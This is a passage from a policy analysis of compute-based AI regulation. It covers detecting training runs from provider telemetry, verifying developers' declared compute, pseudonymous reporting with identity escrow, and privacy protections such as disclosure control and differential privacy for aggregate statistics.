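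The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold without a new law. SB 53 instead directs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and leaves the decision to the legislature. The Bureau of Industry and Security can amend its own rule and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Quick updates help a threshold keep up with the technology, but they can also let a regulator extend surveillance quickly by lowering it. One safeguard would be to count only computing that takes place after a change, so that past use by customers who stayed below the old threshold is not reported.

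Some AI companies are considering measures that track ability more directly than compute does. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports Anthropic's figures and welcomes shared measures, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out the later reinforcement learning stage, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss is also of no use to a compute provider, which would have to run the customer's model to measure it. Compute remains the quantity an outsider can count without access to the model.

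### Checking what a developer declares

The EU and California rely on developers to declare their own compute, so someone needs to be able to check the figure. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to calculate it. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. The parameter-based method uses the model's design. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A developer that understates one figure must also falsify the other to match, so agreement between the two is evidence of honesty.

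Meta published enough about its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B to estimate its training compute in two ways. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million H100 hours, which gives 4.4 × 10^25 if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak, or 1.44 × 10^18 operations per hour. The second estimate is about 17 percent higher, but the two nearly match if the chips ran at 35 percent. Both estimates are well above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

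A compute provider can confirm how much hardware a customer used without seeing the model, which Erben and colleagues list as an advantage of compute thresholds. The regulator could send the provider the customer's declared chip-hours and ask only whether its bills are consistent with them. The provider would answer yes or no without sharing the full billing history. This check works best for catching declarations that are too high. A declaration is false if it exceeds the total computing the customer rented from all its providers and owned itself. If the customer declares less than that total, the difference may be failed experiments or services for its own users, and the provider cannot tell from the bill which jobs went into the final model.

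Deciding which jobs should count is difficult even for the developer. Erben and colleagues suggest including all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a released model, with specific exclusions. A provider that counts everything a customer runs will therefore often get a higher total than an honest developer, so a mismatch should prompt a question before any penalty.

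Checking declared runs does not reveal undeclared ones, so the study also discusses protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Reports sent only when a customer crosses the compute threshold would serve the same purpose while intruding less on privacy than continuous monitoring. If the customer had filed no declaration, the regulator would know from the report which company to ask.

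## Recognizing a training run without reading the customer's data

A compute threshold applies to operations whatever their purpose, so a provider that has to report only training runs must tell them apart from other heavy computing. To avoid opening the customer's code or data, the provider can use telemetry, meaning physical and usage readings from chips and networks, such as power draw and traffic.

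Training is hardest to distinguish from inference (running a finished model to answer requests), because both use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic. But training also works backward through the model after each batch of examples to calculate how every weight should change. In a large run, all the chips then exchange their results before starting the next batch. Inference has no such step, and a provider can measure the traces this difference leaves.

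### From the order form to the chip

The table runs roughly from the least intrusive evidence to the most intrusive.

| What the provider looks at | What suggests training | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Order form and bill | Thousands of chips on a fast network, rented for weeks | The project's size and budget |
| Internet traffic | Very little, whereas a public chatbot has a steady flow | How busy the customer's service is |
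| Power draw of the cluster | A regular rise and fall, about once a second | When the job runs and how long each training step takes |
| Traffic between machines | Fixed groups of chips exchanging data in a steady rhythm | How the developer has divided the model among the chips |
| Counters on each chip | Repeating patterns in power and memory use | Memory needs and some features of the model's design |
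| Code and data | Direct proof | Nearly everything |

A provider needs to go further down the table only for the few customers that rent enough chips for a large run.

Power draw can indicate a training run because the chips compute and pause in near lockstep. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Such swings are visible from outside the data center. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), the utility Dominion recorded, in a year of grid measurements, a data-center load that rose and fell every 2.5 seconds, which observers first mistook for a stability problem. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) looks for synchronized training in the readings that grid operators already collect.

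Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could find this rhythm. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter needed only two readings a second. But the rhythm may soon disappear from the power supply, because rapid swings can damage generators and engineers are developing equipment to remove them. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that uses filters and batteries at each rack of chips to spread changes in the power drawn from the grid over tens of seconds.

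Network records contain more detail. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei Cloud researchers and academics in Hong Kong built to find out why training jobs run slowly. Its records list which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. From one minute of records, the system correctly identified which chips belonged to which job. However, it runs on a platform for training language models, so this result does not show that traffic can distinguish training from other work in which machines constantly exchange data, such as weather simulation.

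### A rule with three limits

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a simple rule for sorting jobs. The provider first asks the customer what the job is. If the customer says it is training, the provider needs no further test. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total operations, throughput (operations per second) and bandwidth between machines (gigabytes per second) with set limits.

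- If all three figures reach their limits, the job counts as "training."
- If one or two do, it counts as "potentially training," and someone should look into it.
- If none does, it counts as "non-training."

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the proposed limit on total operations is 10^24, because a developer could combine several smaller jobs across accounts or providers. The throughput limit would be low enough that a developer who stayed under it would need at least three to four years to train a leading model. For a run of 10^26 operations, three years works out to about 10^18 operations per second, or some 2,600 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed. The bandwidth limit would match the fast links in AI clusters.

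The rule is most reliable when it clears a job, since nobody can complete a very large run quickly while staying below all three limits. It is much weaker as proof of training, because exceeding the limits shows only that a customer could have trained a large model. A company that serves a chatbot on 400 H100s for a year exceeds the limit on total operations, so the rule labels it "potentially training." A climate research group that uses 5,000 closely linked H100s for a month exceeds all three limits, so the rule labels its work "training" although it has trained nothing.

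Seferis and Fist accept such errors because they would rather inspect some jobs needlessly than miss a dangerous one. They assume that false alarms do little harm because only a few companies can afford frontier training. But 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, so inspections would cover many companies that could not afford a run of 10^26 operations.

The procedure also retrieves the customer's identity at the start, although none of the three comparisons uses it. A provider could classify jobs by account number and look up the customer only if the result warrants it.

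### Reading the chips once a second

Classifiers, which are programs that learn from labeled examples, can draw a finer distinction. Heim and colleagues described earlier classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on a set of AI jobs collected at MIT, but warned that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) brought the error rate below 2 percent using nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard. These cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Collecting them once a second does not measurably slow the customer's work.

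The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. The researchers tested it only on runs it had not learned from.

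The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). Accuracy falls when a developer disguises training in a way that was not in the classifier's own training data.

Much of this success comes from patterns over time. The researchers also tried a fixed rule based on how many operations a chip performs for each byte of data it moves, but 35.3 percent of the 286 set-ups that involved no training fell within the range typical of training.

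The main gap in the evidence is scale. The experiments used at most eight chips in one machine, while the runs regulators care about use tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be just as distinctive, because the chips have to communicate so much, but they have not tested this.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

A 3 percent error rate is a problem when training runs are rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 large jobs, of which 50 are training runs, and the study's rates apply to each job.

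| | Jobs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 50 | 50 × 0.989 ≈ 49 |
| Other work | 9,950 | 9,950 × 0.0306 ≈ 304 |
| Total | 10,000 | 353 |

Only 49 of the 353 alarms are correct, about one in seven. If each alarm led to a report, the regulator would receive details of 304 customers that had trained nothing. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.5 percent for even half of the alarms to be correct. In the study itself, about 97 percent of the alarms were correct because more than 60 percent of the runs were training.

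A high compute threshold helps more than a slightly better classifier would. If the provider first excludes every job below the threshold and 200 remain, including all 50 training runs, a classifier with the same error rates raises 49 correct alarms and about 5 false ones.

The example is also simplified, because the study's rates apply to 30-second windows, not whole jobs. A 100-day job contains 288,000 such windows, so practically every job would trigger an alarm if one flagged window were enough. If the provider waited until most windows looked like training, random errors would hardly matter and the false-positive rate could fall well below 3 percent. The size of the drop would depend on whether the errors are random or come from a few kinds of work that resemble training throughout.

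Kimpson and colleagues reduced random errors by combining the evidence from five-minute windows over a full day. Their method raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that included no large training run. They also point out that some ordinary inference has a regular cycle like training, for example when a company tests a model on a large batch of questions. Watching such a job for longer would not show that it isn't training.

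An alarm should therefore lead to a second check before anyone reports the customer. The provider could start with internet traffic, which it already meters and sometimes bills for. A steady flow of requests and answers suggests a public chatbot. For jobs with little outside traffic, such as simulations, the provider could ask the customer what it is running. If the second check cleared 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the correct ones, about 47 correct and 15 false alarms would remain, so about three in four would be correct. The second check needs to use different evidence from the first, because otherwise it would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

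The provider could also test whether the customer's declaration is true. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 chip drew during permitted work and trained a model to recognize the pattern. The model raised an alarm only when at least three of five successive time windows did not match, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The regulator would learn only whether the work matched the declaration.

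One false alarm every 8.8 hours is too many for constant monitoring, because separate monitors on 1,000 chips would together raise about 2,700 a day. The method is better suited to a short test on a few chips after another check has raised doubts. It also needs a recording of every kind of work the customer declares. When Kimpson included only recordings of text generation, the monitor flagged an idle chip as suspicious 99.97 percent of the time.

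### What telemetry gives away

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine readings "privacy-preserving" because the software never reads the model's weights, the training data or the settings. But an analyst can infer some of what the software does not read.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded only the power and temperature of Nvidia chips running language models, seven times a second for two minutes. From these readings, their classifier identified which of four families a model belonged to with an average accuracy of 89 percent. Within the two families they examined further, it correctly identified the number of layers or of attention heads, two basic features of a model's design, in every test. They assumed an attacker who rents part of the same chip and needs no special access.

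The experiment used small, published models performing inference, and the classifier only had to choose from a short list, so it does not show that anyone could work out the design of a new, secret model from its power draw. Still, seven readings per second is not far from the one per second that Rahman and Tajdari propose, and their list also includes memory use, which gives some indication of a model's size.

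When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem to Nvidia, the company replied that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. A developer that followed this advice would switch off the readings that the classifier needs.

Network records can also reveal details that customers usually keep from the provider. The system that Jiang and colleagues built determined how each job divided its model among the chips, and reconstructed the timing of the training steps with an error below 0.3 percent. Very fine physical measurements may even expose the model's parameters, which *Kraken* (2026) infers from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. One reading a second contains far less information, which is a good reason for a rule to limit how often a provider may take them.

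A provider can reduce the exposure by classifying jobs on its own machines, passing on only the result and deleting the readings. It can also take brief samples, since the classifier was almost as accurate with 5-second windows as with 30-second ones. Rahman and Tajdari recommend classifying in two stages, first separating AI from other work and then separating training from inference. The second stage uses only patterns, not absolute levels of memory and power, so the provider could discard those levels after the first stage.

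### Who could alter the readings

A customer that rents chips controls its own programs but usually not the system software underneath. An independent provider can therefore collect the readings itself, and the regulator has to trust the provider to report them honestly.

A developer with its own data center controls all the software, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that it could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. A better classifier would not help, because the readings it analyzed would still be false. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold for these operators only if the hardware prevents tampering, for instance by having the chips sign their own readings.

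The alternative is a sensor that the operator does not control. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. But a regulator would need physical access to the chips and probably a constant presence on site. The probe also took 10 million readings a second, so it could give the regulator much more revealing data than the chip's own counters do.

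A meter on the building's power supply would intrude less, because it needs only two readings a second and combines the signals of thousands of chips. But Kimpson and colleagues have so far tested this approach only on simulated data, and batteries installed to protect the grid could remove the rhythm in power draw that the meter is meant to detect.

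## Reporting under pseudonyms, with the identity held in escrow

Even a good check on billing data and telemetry will flag some customers that have not trained a model. A provider can send the regulator a pseudonymous report on a flagged customer, with a code in place of the customer's name. With identity escrow, a separate party holds the link between code and name and reveals the name only under set conditions. Revealing the name is called unmasking.

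### From the report to the name

Suppose a rule requires reports on customers that pass 10^25 operations. Reporting could then work as follows:

1. The provider sends the regulator a code, the customer's total operations rounded to the nearest power of ten, and the date.
2. It sends the escrow holder the same code with the customer's name, and no figures.
3. The regulator asks the provider to pass a question to the customer: is this a training run, and have you declared it? The customer answers under the code, and the provider confirms whether its records fit the answer.
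4. If the customer doesn't reply, or the answer does not fit, the regulator asks the escrow holder for the name. The request has to state the code, the legal ground and the evidence.
5. The escrow holder checks the request and releases that one name.
6. It records the release and, where possible, notifies the customer.

A company that was running a chatbot can clear itself at the third step without the government learning who it is. In the earlier example of 353 alarms, 304 companies could stay anonymous this way. A developer that has declared its run reveals the identity behind its code when it points to its declaration, but the regulator already knew its name.

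The escrow holder learns that the companies on its list are large customers. Providers can limit this by registering every customer that reaches a hundredth of the threshold, so a name on the list does not mean that a report exists.

The provider could also hold the names in escrow itself, which would avoid making another copy of them. But a provider with a financial stake in the developer might delay releasing a name or warn its customer, so a separate holder is safer in that case.

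Pseudonyms are worthwhile only if most of them stay masked. If the regulator unmasked 45 of every 50, the escrow would add cost and delay to protect five companies. Pseudonyms therefore suit a low threshold, which catches many harmless customers, better than a very high one, where the regulator may be able to guess the company from the size or location of the run.

### Making the code

The obvious way to make a code for a company is to hash its register number. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length, and always gives the same string for the same input. Nobody can feasibly work out the input from the string, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the strings match. If there are few possible register numbers, they can find the company's by trying them all.

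Company numbers are easy to recover from their hashes because there are few enough to try them all. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies companies and other organizations worldwide, and the foundation that runs the system publishes the register for free. *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026) counts more than 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026, or more than 3.35 million including those of organizations that have ceased to operate. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second could hash the whole register in under four seconds. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warned companies in 2024 that hashed data is not anonymous, and noted that a computer can recover a hashed Social Security number in seconds by trying every possibility. Social Security numbers have nine digits, which allows a billion possibilities, about 300 times the number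 of LEIs.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test a guess at the company's name. A random token has no mathematical connection to the company. The provider draws a number and records it next to the name in a table. Someone who steals the key to a keyed hash can unmask every report made with it by hashing each name in the register. With tokens, the thief needs the table, and the provider can permanently cut the link for one customer by deleting that customer's row.

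| Code | Reports on one company that the regulator can link | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash of the LEI | All, from every provider | Anyone can recover the name in seconds |
| Keyed hash with a different key at each provider | Those from the same provider | A run split between two providers looks like two customers |
| Keyed hash with one key for all providers | All, from every provider | One leak anywhere unmasks everybody |
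| One random token per customer, chosen by the provider | Those from the same provider | Somebody has to guard the table |
| A new random token for each report | None | The regulator cannot add up a customer's use |

Some linking of a customer's jobs is necessary. To catch split training runs, Seferis and Fist propose adding up all the jobs under one customer identifier, which must stay the same over time and match across providers. They suggest using such identifiers instead of legal names, and expect the exchange to be easy because fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. They do not specify how to make the identifiers.

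The code also has to last at least as long as the look-back window. If a rule counts jobs over a year but the codes change every January, a run from October to March will look like the work of two customers. But a longer-lasting code reveals more, because identifying the customer in one report then exposes their whole history. If the provider has already added up each customer's jobs, a new code for each report is enough.

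Providers can use an oblivious pseudorandom function to compute the same code for a company without sharing a key. The provider converts the LEI into a number x, raises it to a secret random power r, and sends x^r to a central key holder. The key holder raises this to its own secret power k and returns x^(rk). The provider then removes r, which leaves x^k as the code. The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work out the powers from the results. The key holder never sees which company the code is for, and the providers never learn k. A provider could still submit the LEIs of companies it is curious about and compare the codes with those in any reports it has seen, so the key holder has to limit the number of requests.

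A developer could also rent through two subsidiaries with different LEIs. Basing the code on the ultimate parent would close this gap. Kech reports that 99 percent of registrants have supplied information on their parents, so providers would often have a starting point for identifying the ultimate parent.

### A common code in the stock market

American financial regulators already use a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, that gives each investor in US stocks and options one code shared across all brokers. According to Mondaq's *SEC grants further relief from including personally identifiable information in CAT reporting*, brokers submit a transformed version of the investor's Social Security number, and the system generates the code from it.

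Brokers used to report names, addresses and years of birth as well. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exempted them from doing so for most individual investors, and said in the Federal Register that the benefits "no longer justify the associated risks." In January 2026 it approved a lasting change to the system's rules in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). The amendment also requires the operator to ensure that previously reported customer data is deleted, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*.

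The operator, CAT LLC (2025), argued that regulators could still follow one customer across brokers and exchanges and could get the name from a broker when they needed it. It was responding in part to a concern, raised in a letter, that losing the names would make it harder to pursue wrongdoers, including foreign ones. The extra request takes time, but a delay of a few days would usually matter less for training runs that last for weeks.

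According to Mondaq, brokers still had to report LEIs where they applied after the 2025 exemption, and anyone can look up which entity an LEI belongs to. That requirement would not work well in compute oversight, where nearly all the customers of interest are companies, because an LEI next to the code would reveal who they are.

### Group signatures and split keys

Cryptography can also let the developer sign a report without giving its name. *Group Signatures* (Chaum and van Heyst, 1991) introduced a kind of digital signature that any member of a group can make on the group's behalf. Anyone can check that some member signed, but only a designated authority can identify the signer. *An Identity Escrow Scheme with Appointed Verifiers* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya) gives the example of a purchasing department whose staff sign orders anonymously, but whose manager can find out who placed an order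 if a sports car arrives instead of pencils.

For compute oversight, the group could consist of companies whose identity an official body has verified. A developer would sign the notice of its training run, and the regulator would check the signature with the group's public key. With signatures, unlike with a simple code, the provider cannot invent a customer, and nobody can attribute a run to a company that did not sign for it. But ordinary group signatures cannot be linked, so the regulator could not add up one developer's runs. To make that possible, the developer would have to include the same code in every notice, and the scheme would have to prevent it from using a second one.

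In cryptography, "identity escrow" is the counterpart of group signatures for proving membership in a live exchange, such as a login. Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank proposed it in 1998. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya explain that any group signature scheme can be converted into an identity escrow scheme and vice versa. In their model, each proof of membership specifies in advance the condition under which the user may lose anonymity. When someone later asks for the identity, the authority first checks that the request cites the condition attached to that session. A rule could attach the grounds for unmasking to each report in the same way, so that a government that widened the grounds next year could not apply the new grounds to last year's reports. The mathematics only ties the wording of the condition to the report, so a person still has to judge whether the condition has been met.

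A single authority could abuse its power to open reports, so the designer can split the key among several holders. To require three holders out of five, the designer hides the key s in a formula with two random numbers a and b:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

The five holders receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Any three of these values determine the curve and therefore s, which is f(0). If the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, any two values fit every possible s equally well, so they reveal nothing about s. In *Failsafe Key Escrow*, Kilian and Leighton (1994) discuss a related arrangement for encryption, in which users split their secret keys among trustees who can rebuild them on a court order.

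If each of the five holders had an independent 5 percent chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance of three or more break-ins would be about 0.1 percent. To keep those risks independent, the holders should run different software and answer to different institutions, not be five offices of one ministry. Never assembling the key is also safer. Each holder can instead apply its own share to one encrypted name and pass on the result, and three results together reveal only that name.

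### Who may unmask a customer, and when

If the regulator can approve its own requests for identities, the escrow is only an internal procedure. The escrow holder is more independent, but it is not especially qualified to judge whether a suspicion is reasonable. One solution is to let the holder approve requests that rest on a fact it can check and have a judge decide the rest.

Checkable facts could include a customer's failure to answer within 14 days, or a total across providers that passes a second, higher threshold. A suspicion that the customer answered falsely would go to the judge, along with the provider's evidence. An open-ended ground, like the national-security wording in the 2024 US proposal, would let the regulator unmask almost anyone.

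A 100-day training run leaves time to decide carefully whether to release an identity. The rule could allow ten working days for an ordinary request and one day for an emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights, with a judge reviewing the emergency release afterward.

An appeal is most useful before the name is released, because officials who have seen it will still know it afterward. The provider can forward the notice to the customer, whose lawyer can object under the pseudonym. If a warning would give the customer time to destroy evidence, the judge could postpone the notice for a fixed period. If an appeal succeeds after the release, the court can still order officials to delete the name and not use it.

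### What the fight over encryption keys shows

The main objections to escrow come from a long dispute about encryption. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a master key that the government would hold in escrow and release to law enforcement. The government eventually abandoned the plan. Eleven security researchers examined such systems in general in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) and found good reason to believe that nobody could yet run them securely and economically on a large scale. When American and British officials again asked for access to encrypted data, most of the same researchers renewed their criticism. *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann and 14 co-authors, 2015) summarizes it.

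Their objection that escrow creates a single, valuable target applies to names too. Neumann recalls that Chinese agents hacked into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn whom the US government was watching. That database is more like a list of unmasked customers than a store of encryption keys. Stolen names would still do less damage than stolen Clipper keys, because the thief would learn who buys a lot of computing but could not read anyone's messages or models.

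Insider abuse is also a risk for both. Abelson and colleagues warned that national agencies might misuse their access to help their own country's companies. Officials would be tempted to do this in AI, because the names can reveal which foreign firm is preparing a large model.

Expanding use of the escrowed names may be the hardest problem to prevent. Neumann argues that if one country's law enforcement gets access to encrypted messages, others will demand it, and somebody will have to decide which governments to trust. Other agencies and governments could also demand access to a table of names. The change to the stock-market database shows that a government can also reduce what it collects, although by then it had been collecting names for some time. If the law let the escrow holder disclose names to only one regulator, and only on listed grounds, a government would at least have to change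 the law publicly before expanding their use.

Other objections depend on the police wanting fast, secret access to encryption keys. US rules at the time required escrow agents to answer requests within two hours, day and night. Abelson and colleagues objected that this left too little time to check whether a request was genuine, and Neumann adds that fast access makes it impractical to split keys or store them offline. The police also wanted access without the user's knowledge, although the user was the person most likely to notice a mistake. A regulator of training runs can usually wait several days and notify the customer, so these objections would apply only if the reporting rule demanded speed and secrecy.

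Scale is another difference. Abelson and colleagues expected a universal system to involve thousands of products, more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies and hundreds of billions of keys. They accepted that small systems are not difficult to design. An escrow for fewer than ten frontier providers, one regulator and perhaps a few hundred customers would be small by comparison. Officials on both sides could know each other personally, which would make forged requests easier to spot. Abelson and colleagues estimated that splitting a key at least doubles the cost of holding it, but with so few requests the total cost would be modest.

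The objection that key escrow undermines forward secrecy applies mainly to message content. Forward secrecy means destroying encryption keys right after use so that a later theft cannot expose old messages, whereas key escrow requires somebody to keep those keys. Holding names in escrow does not weaken any encryption, and the provider would have kept the customer's name for billing anyway. But if all reports depend on one permanent secret, such as the key of a keyed hash or the key that opens group signatures, its theft would unmask the customers in years of old reports. Random tokens avoid this if the escrow holder deletes each link between a token and a name once nobody has a reason to ask for it.

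## Aggregate statistics when only a few firms train at the largest scale

A pseudonymous report still describes one customer. For some questions a regulator needs only a total, such as the amount of computing that all customers in a region bought. A total can conceal each customer's figure, but only if there are enough customers and none is much larger than the rest.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, recommended that the US Commerce Department collect such totals. Every six months, cloud companies would report how much compute they had contracted to each region. The aim was to monitor customers below the reporting threshold. A sharp rise in small-scale use by companies in China, for example, could mean that a developer was splitting a large run to avoid a report, or that Chinese companies were sending small jobs abroad to free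 their own chips for training. Companies would share the figures only with the government, partly to avoid antitrust problems.

Regional totals can reveal a problem without naming anyone. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. But totals reveal only large changes. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. If customers in a region normally used 700 million H100-hours in six months, a run split among them would raise the total by about 10 percent. That increase could easily be mistaken for ordinary growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

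Many regional totals would also cover few customers. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. A total for Chinese customers in Japan might consist mostly of Tencent's contract for 15,000 chips.

### Rules for business statistics

Statistical agencies have long had this problem with business data. If a region has only one mining company, the region's mining turnover is that company's turnover. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three tests that agencies apply to each figure in a table before publishing it. In the formulas, X is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest.

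- **Minimum frequency.** The figure is unsafe if it has fewer than a set number of contributors, usually three. With only two, each could subtract its own contribution and find the other's.
- **Dominance.** The figure is unsafe if the largest one or two contributors (or some other set number) account for more than k percent of the total.
- **The p-percent rule.** The figure is unsafe if X − x₁ − x₂ is less than p percent of x₁.

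The p-percent rule protects the largest firm from the second largest, which is in the best position to estimate the largest firm's compute use. The second-largest firm can subtract its own figure from the total to get an upper limit on the largest firm's use. The rule requires this limit to exceed the largest firm's actual use by at least p percent.

Suppose three AI developers in a region use 30, 20 and 2 units of compute, 52 in total. The table applies the rules with p set at 10, as in the formula in the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), a British guide for official statisticians.

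| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | There are three | Publish |
| Largest firm has at most 90 percent | 30 of 52 is 58 percent | Publish |
| Two largest have at most 90.9 percent | 50 of 52 is 96 percent | Suppress |
| p-percent rule, p = 10 | 52 − 30 − 20 = 2, but 10 percent of 30 is 3 | Suppress |

Under the first two rules, the firm that used 20 units can still calculate that its bigger rival used at most 32, which is only 7 percent too high. Hundepool and colleagues prefer the p-percent rule to the two-firm dominance rule, which also suppresses some figures that would give a rival only a poor estimate.

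Suppressing the 52 does not help if readers can work it out from other figures. Suppose five more developers in a second region use 15, 10, 5, 5 and 3 units, 38 in total. The 38 passes the p-percent rule, but if the agency publishes it together with the overall total of 90, anyone can subtract one from the other to get 52. With only two regions, the agency therefore has to withhold either the 38 or the overall total as well.

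Hundepool and colleagues also consider it essential to keep p secret. If the smallest of the three firms had used 3 units instead of 2, the total of 53 would just have passed, and the second-largest firm would have estimated the largest firm's use at no more than 33. If it also knew that p was 10, it could divide 33 by 1.1 and lower that limit to 30, which is exactly what the largest firm used. A regulator that published p in a rule would give every large developer this advantage.

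The overall total of 90 passes the p-percent rule, because 40 units remain after subtracting the two largest firms' use and the rule requires only 3. But the rule assumes that an intruder knows only its own figure. Someone who knew the use of every firm except the largest and the smallest could again conclude that the largest used at most 32.

Hundepool and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which 99 of 100 companies publish their own figures because they are listed on the stock market, so anyone can calculate the last company's figure from the total. They use it to argue against requiring a very high minimum number of contributors, since agencies usually cannot tell how much outsiders know. But a regulator can expect outsiders to know a lot about AI developers.

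### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about any one contributor, and it holds whatever an intruder already knows. An agency achieves it by adding random noise. The definition compares the data with and without one firm. For every possible published result:

probability with the firm ≤ e^ε × probability without the firm

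The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. The designer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so an observer who gave even odds that a firm was in the data could become at most 73 percent sure after seeing the result. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which barely limits what the observer could learn.

NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy relatively mature and notes that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have used it successfully. It also warns that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to judge. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) addresses this problem.

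For totals and counts, a standard method is the Laplace mechanism. The agency draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides, and adds it to the true figure. One formula sets the size of the noise:

noise scale = one contributor's maximum effect on the figure ÷ ε

The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is about 1.41 times the scale. The agency limits each contributor's effect by setting a cap and counting any use above it as equal to the cap.

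The table applies this first to the eight developers from both regions, who used 30, 20, 15, 10, 5, 5, 3 and 2 units, and then to 5,000 mid-sized customers measured in a smaller unit. Every row uses ε = 1.

| Published figure | True value | Maximum effect of one contributor | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise relative to the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total use of the eight developers | 90 | 30 | 42 | 47 percent |
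| Number of developers | 8 | 1 | 1.4 | 18 percent |
| Total use of 5,000 customers | 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.14 percent |

The noise makes the developers' total useless. The published figure would be off by more than 30 units in 37 percent of cases and negative in about one case in 40. The noise distorts the count of developers less, because each firm can change it by only one, but a regulator still could not tell eight firms from nine.

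A lower cap reduces the noise but distorts the total. If the agency counted at most 10 units for each developer, the standard deviation would fall to 14, but the total before noise would fall from 90 to 55. With ε = 10 and the original cap, the standard deviation would be only 4, but the privacy guarantee would be very weak. No algorithm can avoid the conflict between accuracy and privacy, because any method that hides whether the largest firm is in the data must give similar answers for totals of 90 and 60. Publishing the cap would also disclose the largest developer's use if the agency chose 30 because that developer used 30.

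For the 5,000 customers, the agency could use much stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation would be 14, still only 1.4 percent of the total.

Heim and Egan wanted the totals to reveal runs that a developer had split among many accounts, and the noise would not hide such a run. Suppose the agency caps each account at 10^24 operations, or about 700,000 H100-hours. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 million hours, enough to mask any single account. A run of 10^26 operations split among 100 accounts would add 69 million hours. Ordinary growth in demand would make the run much harder to detect than the noise would.

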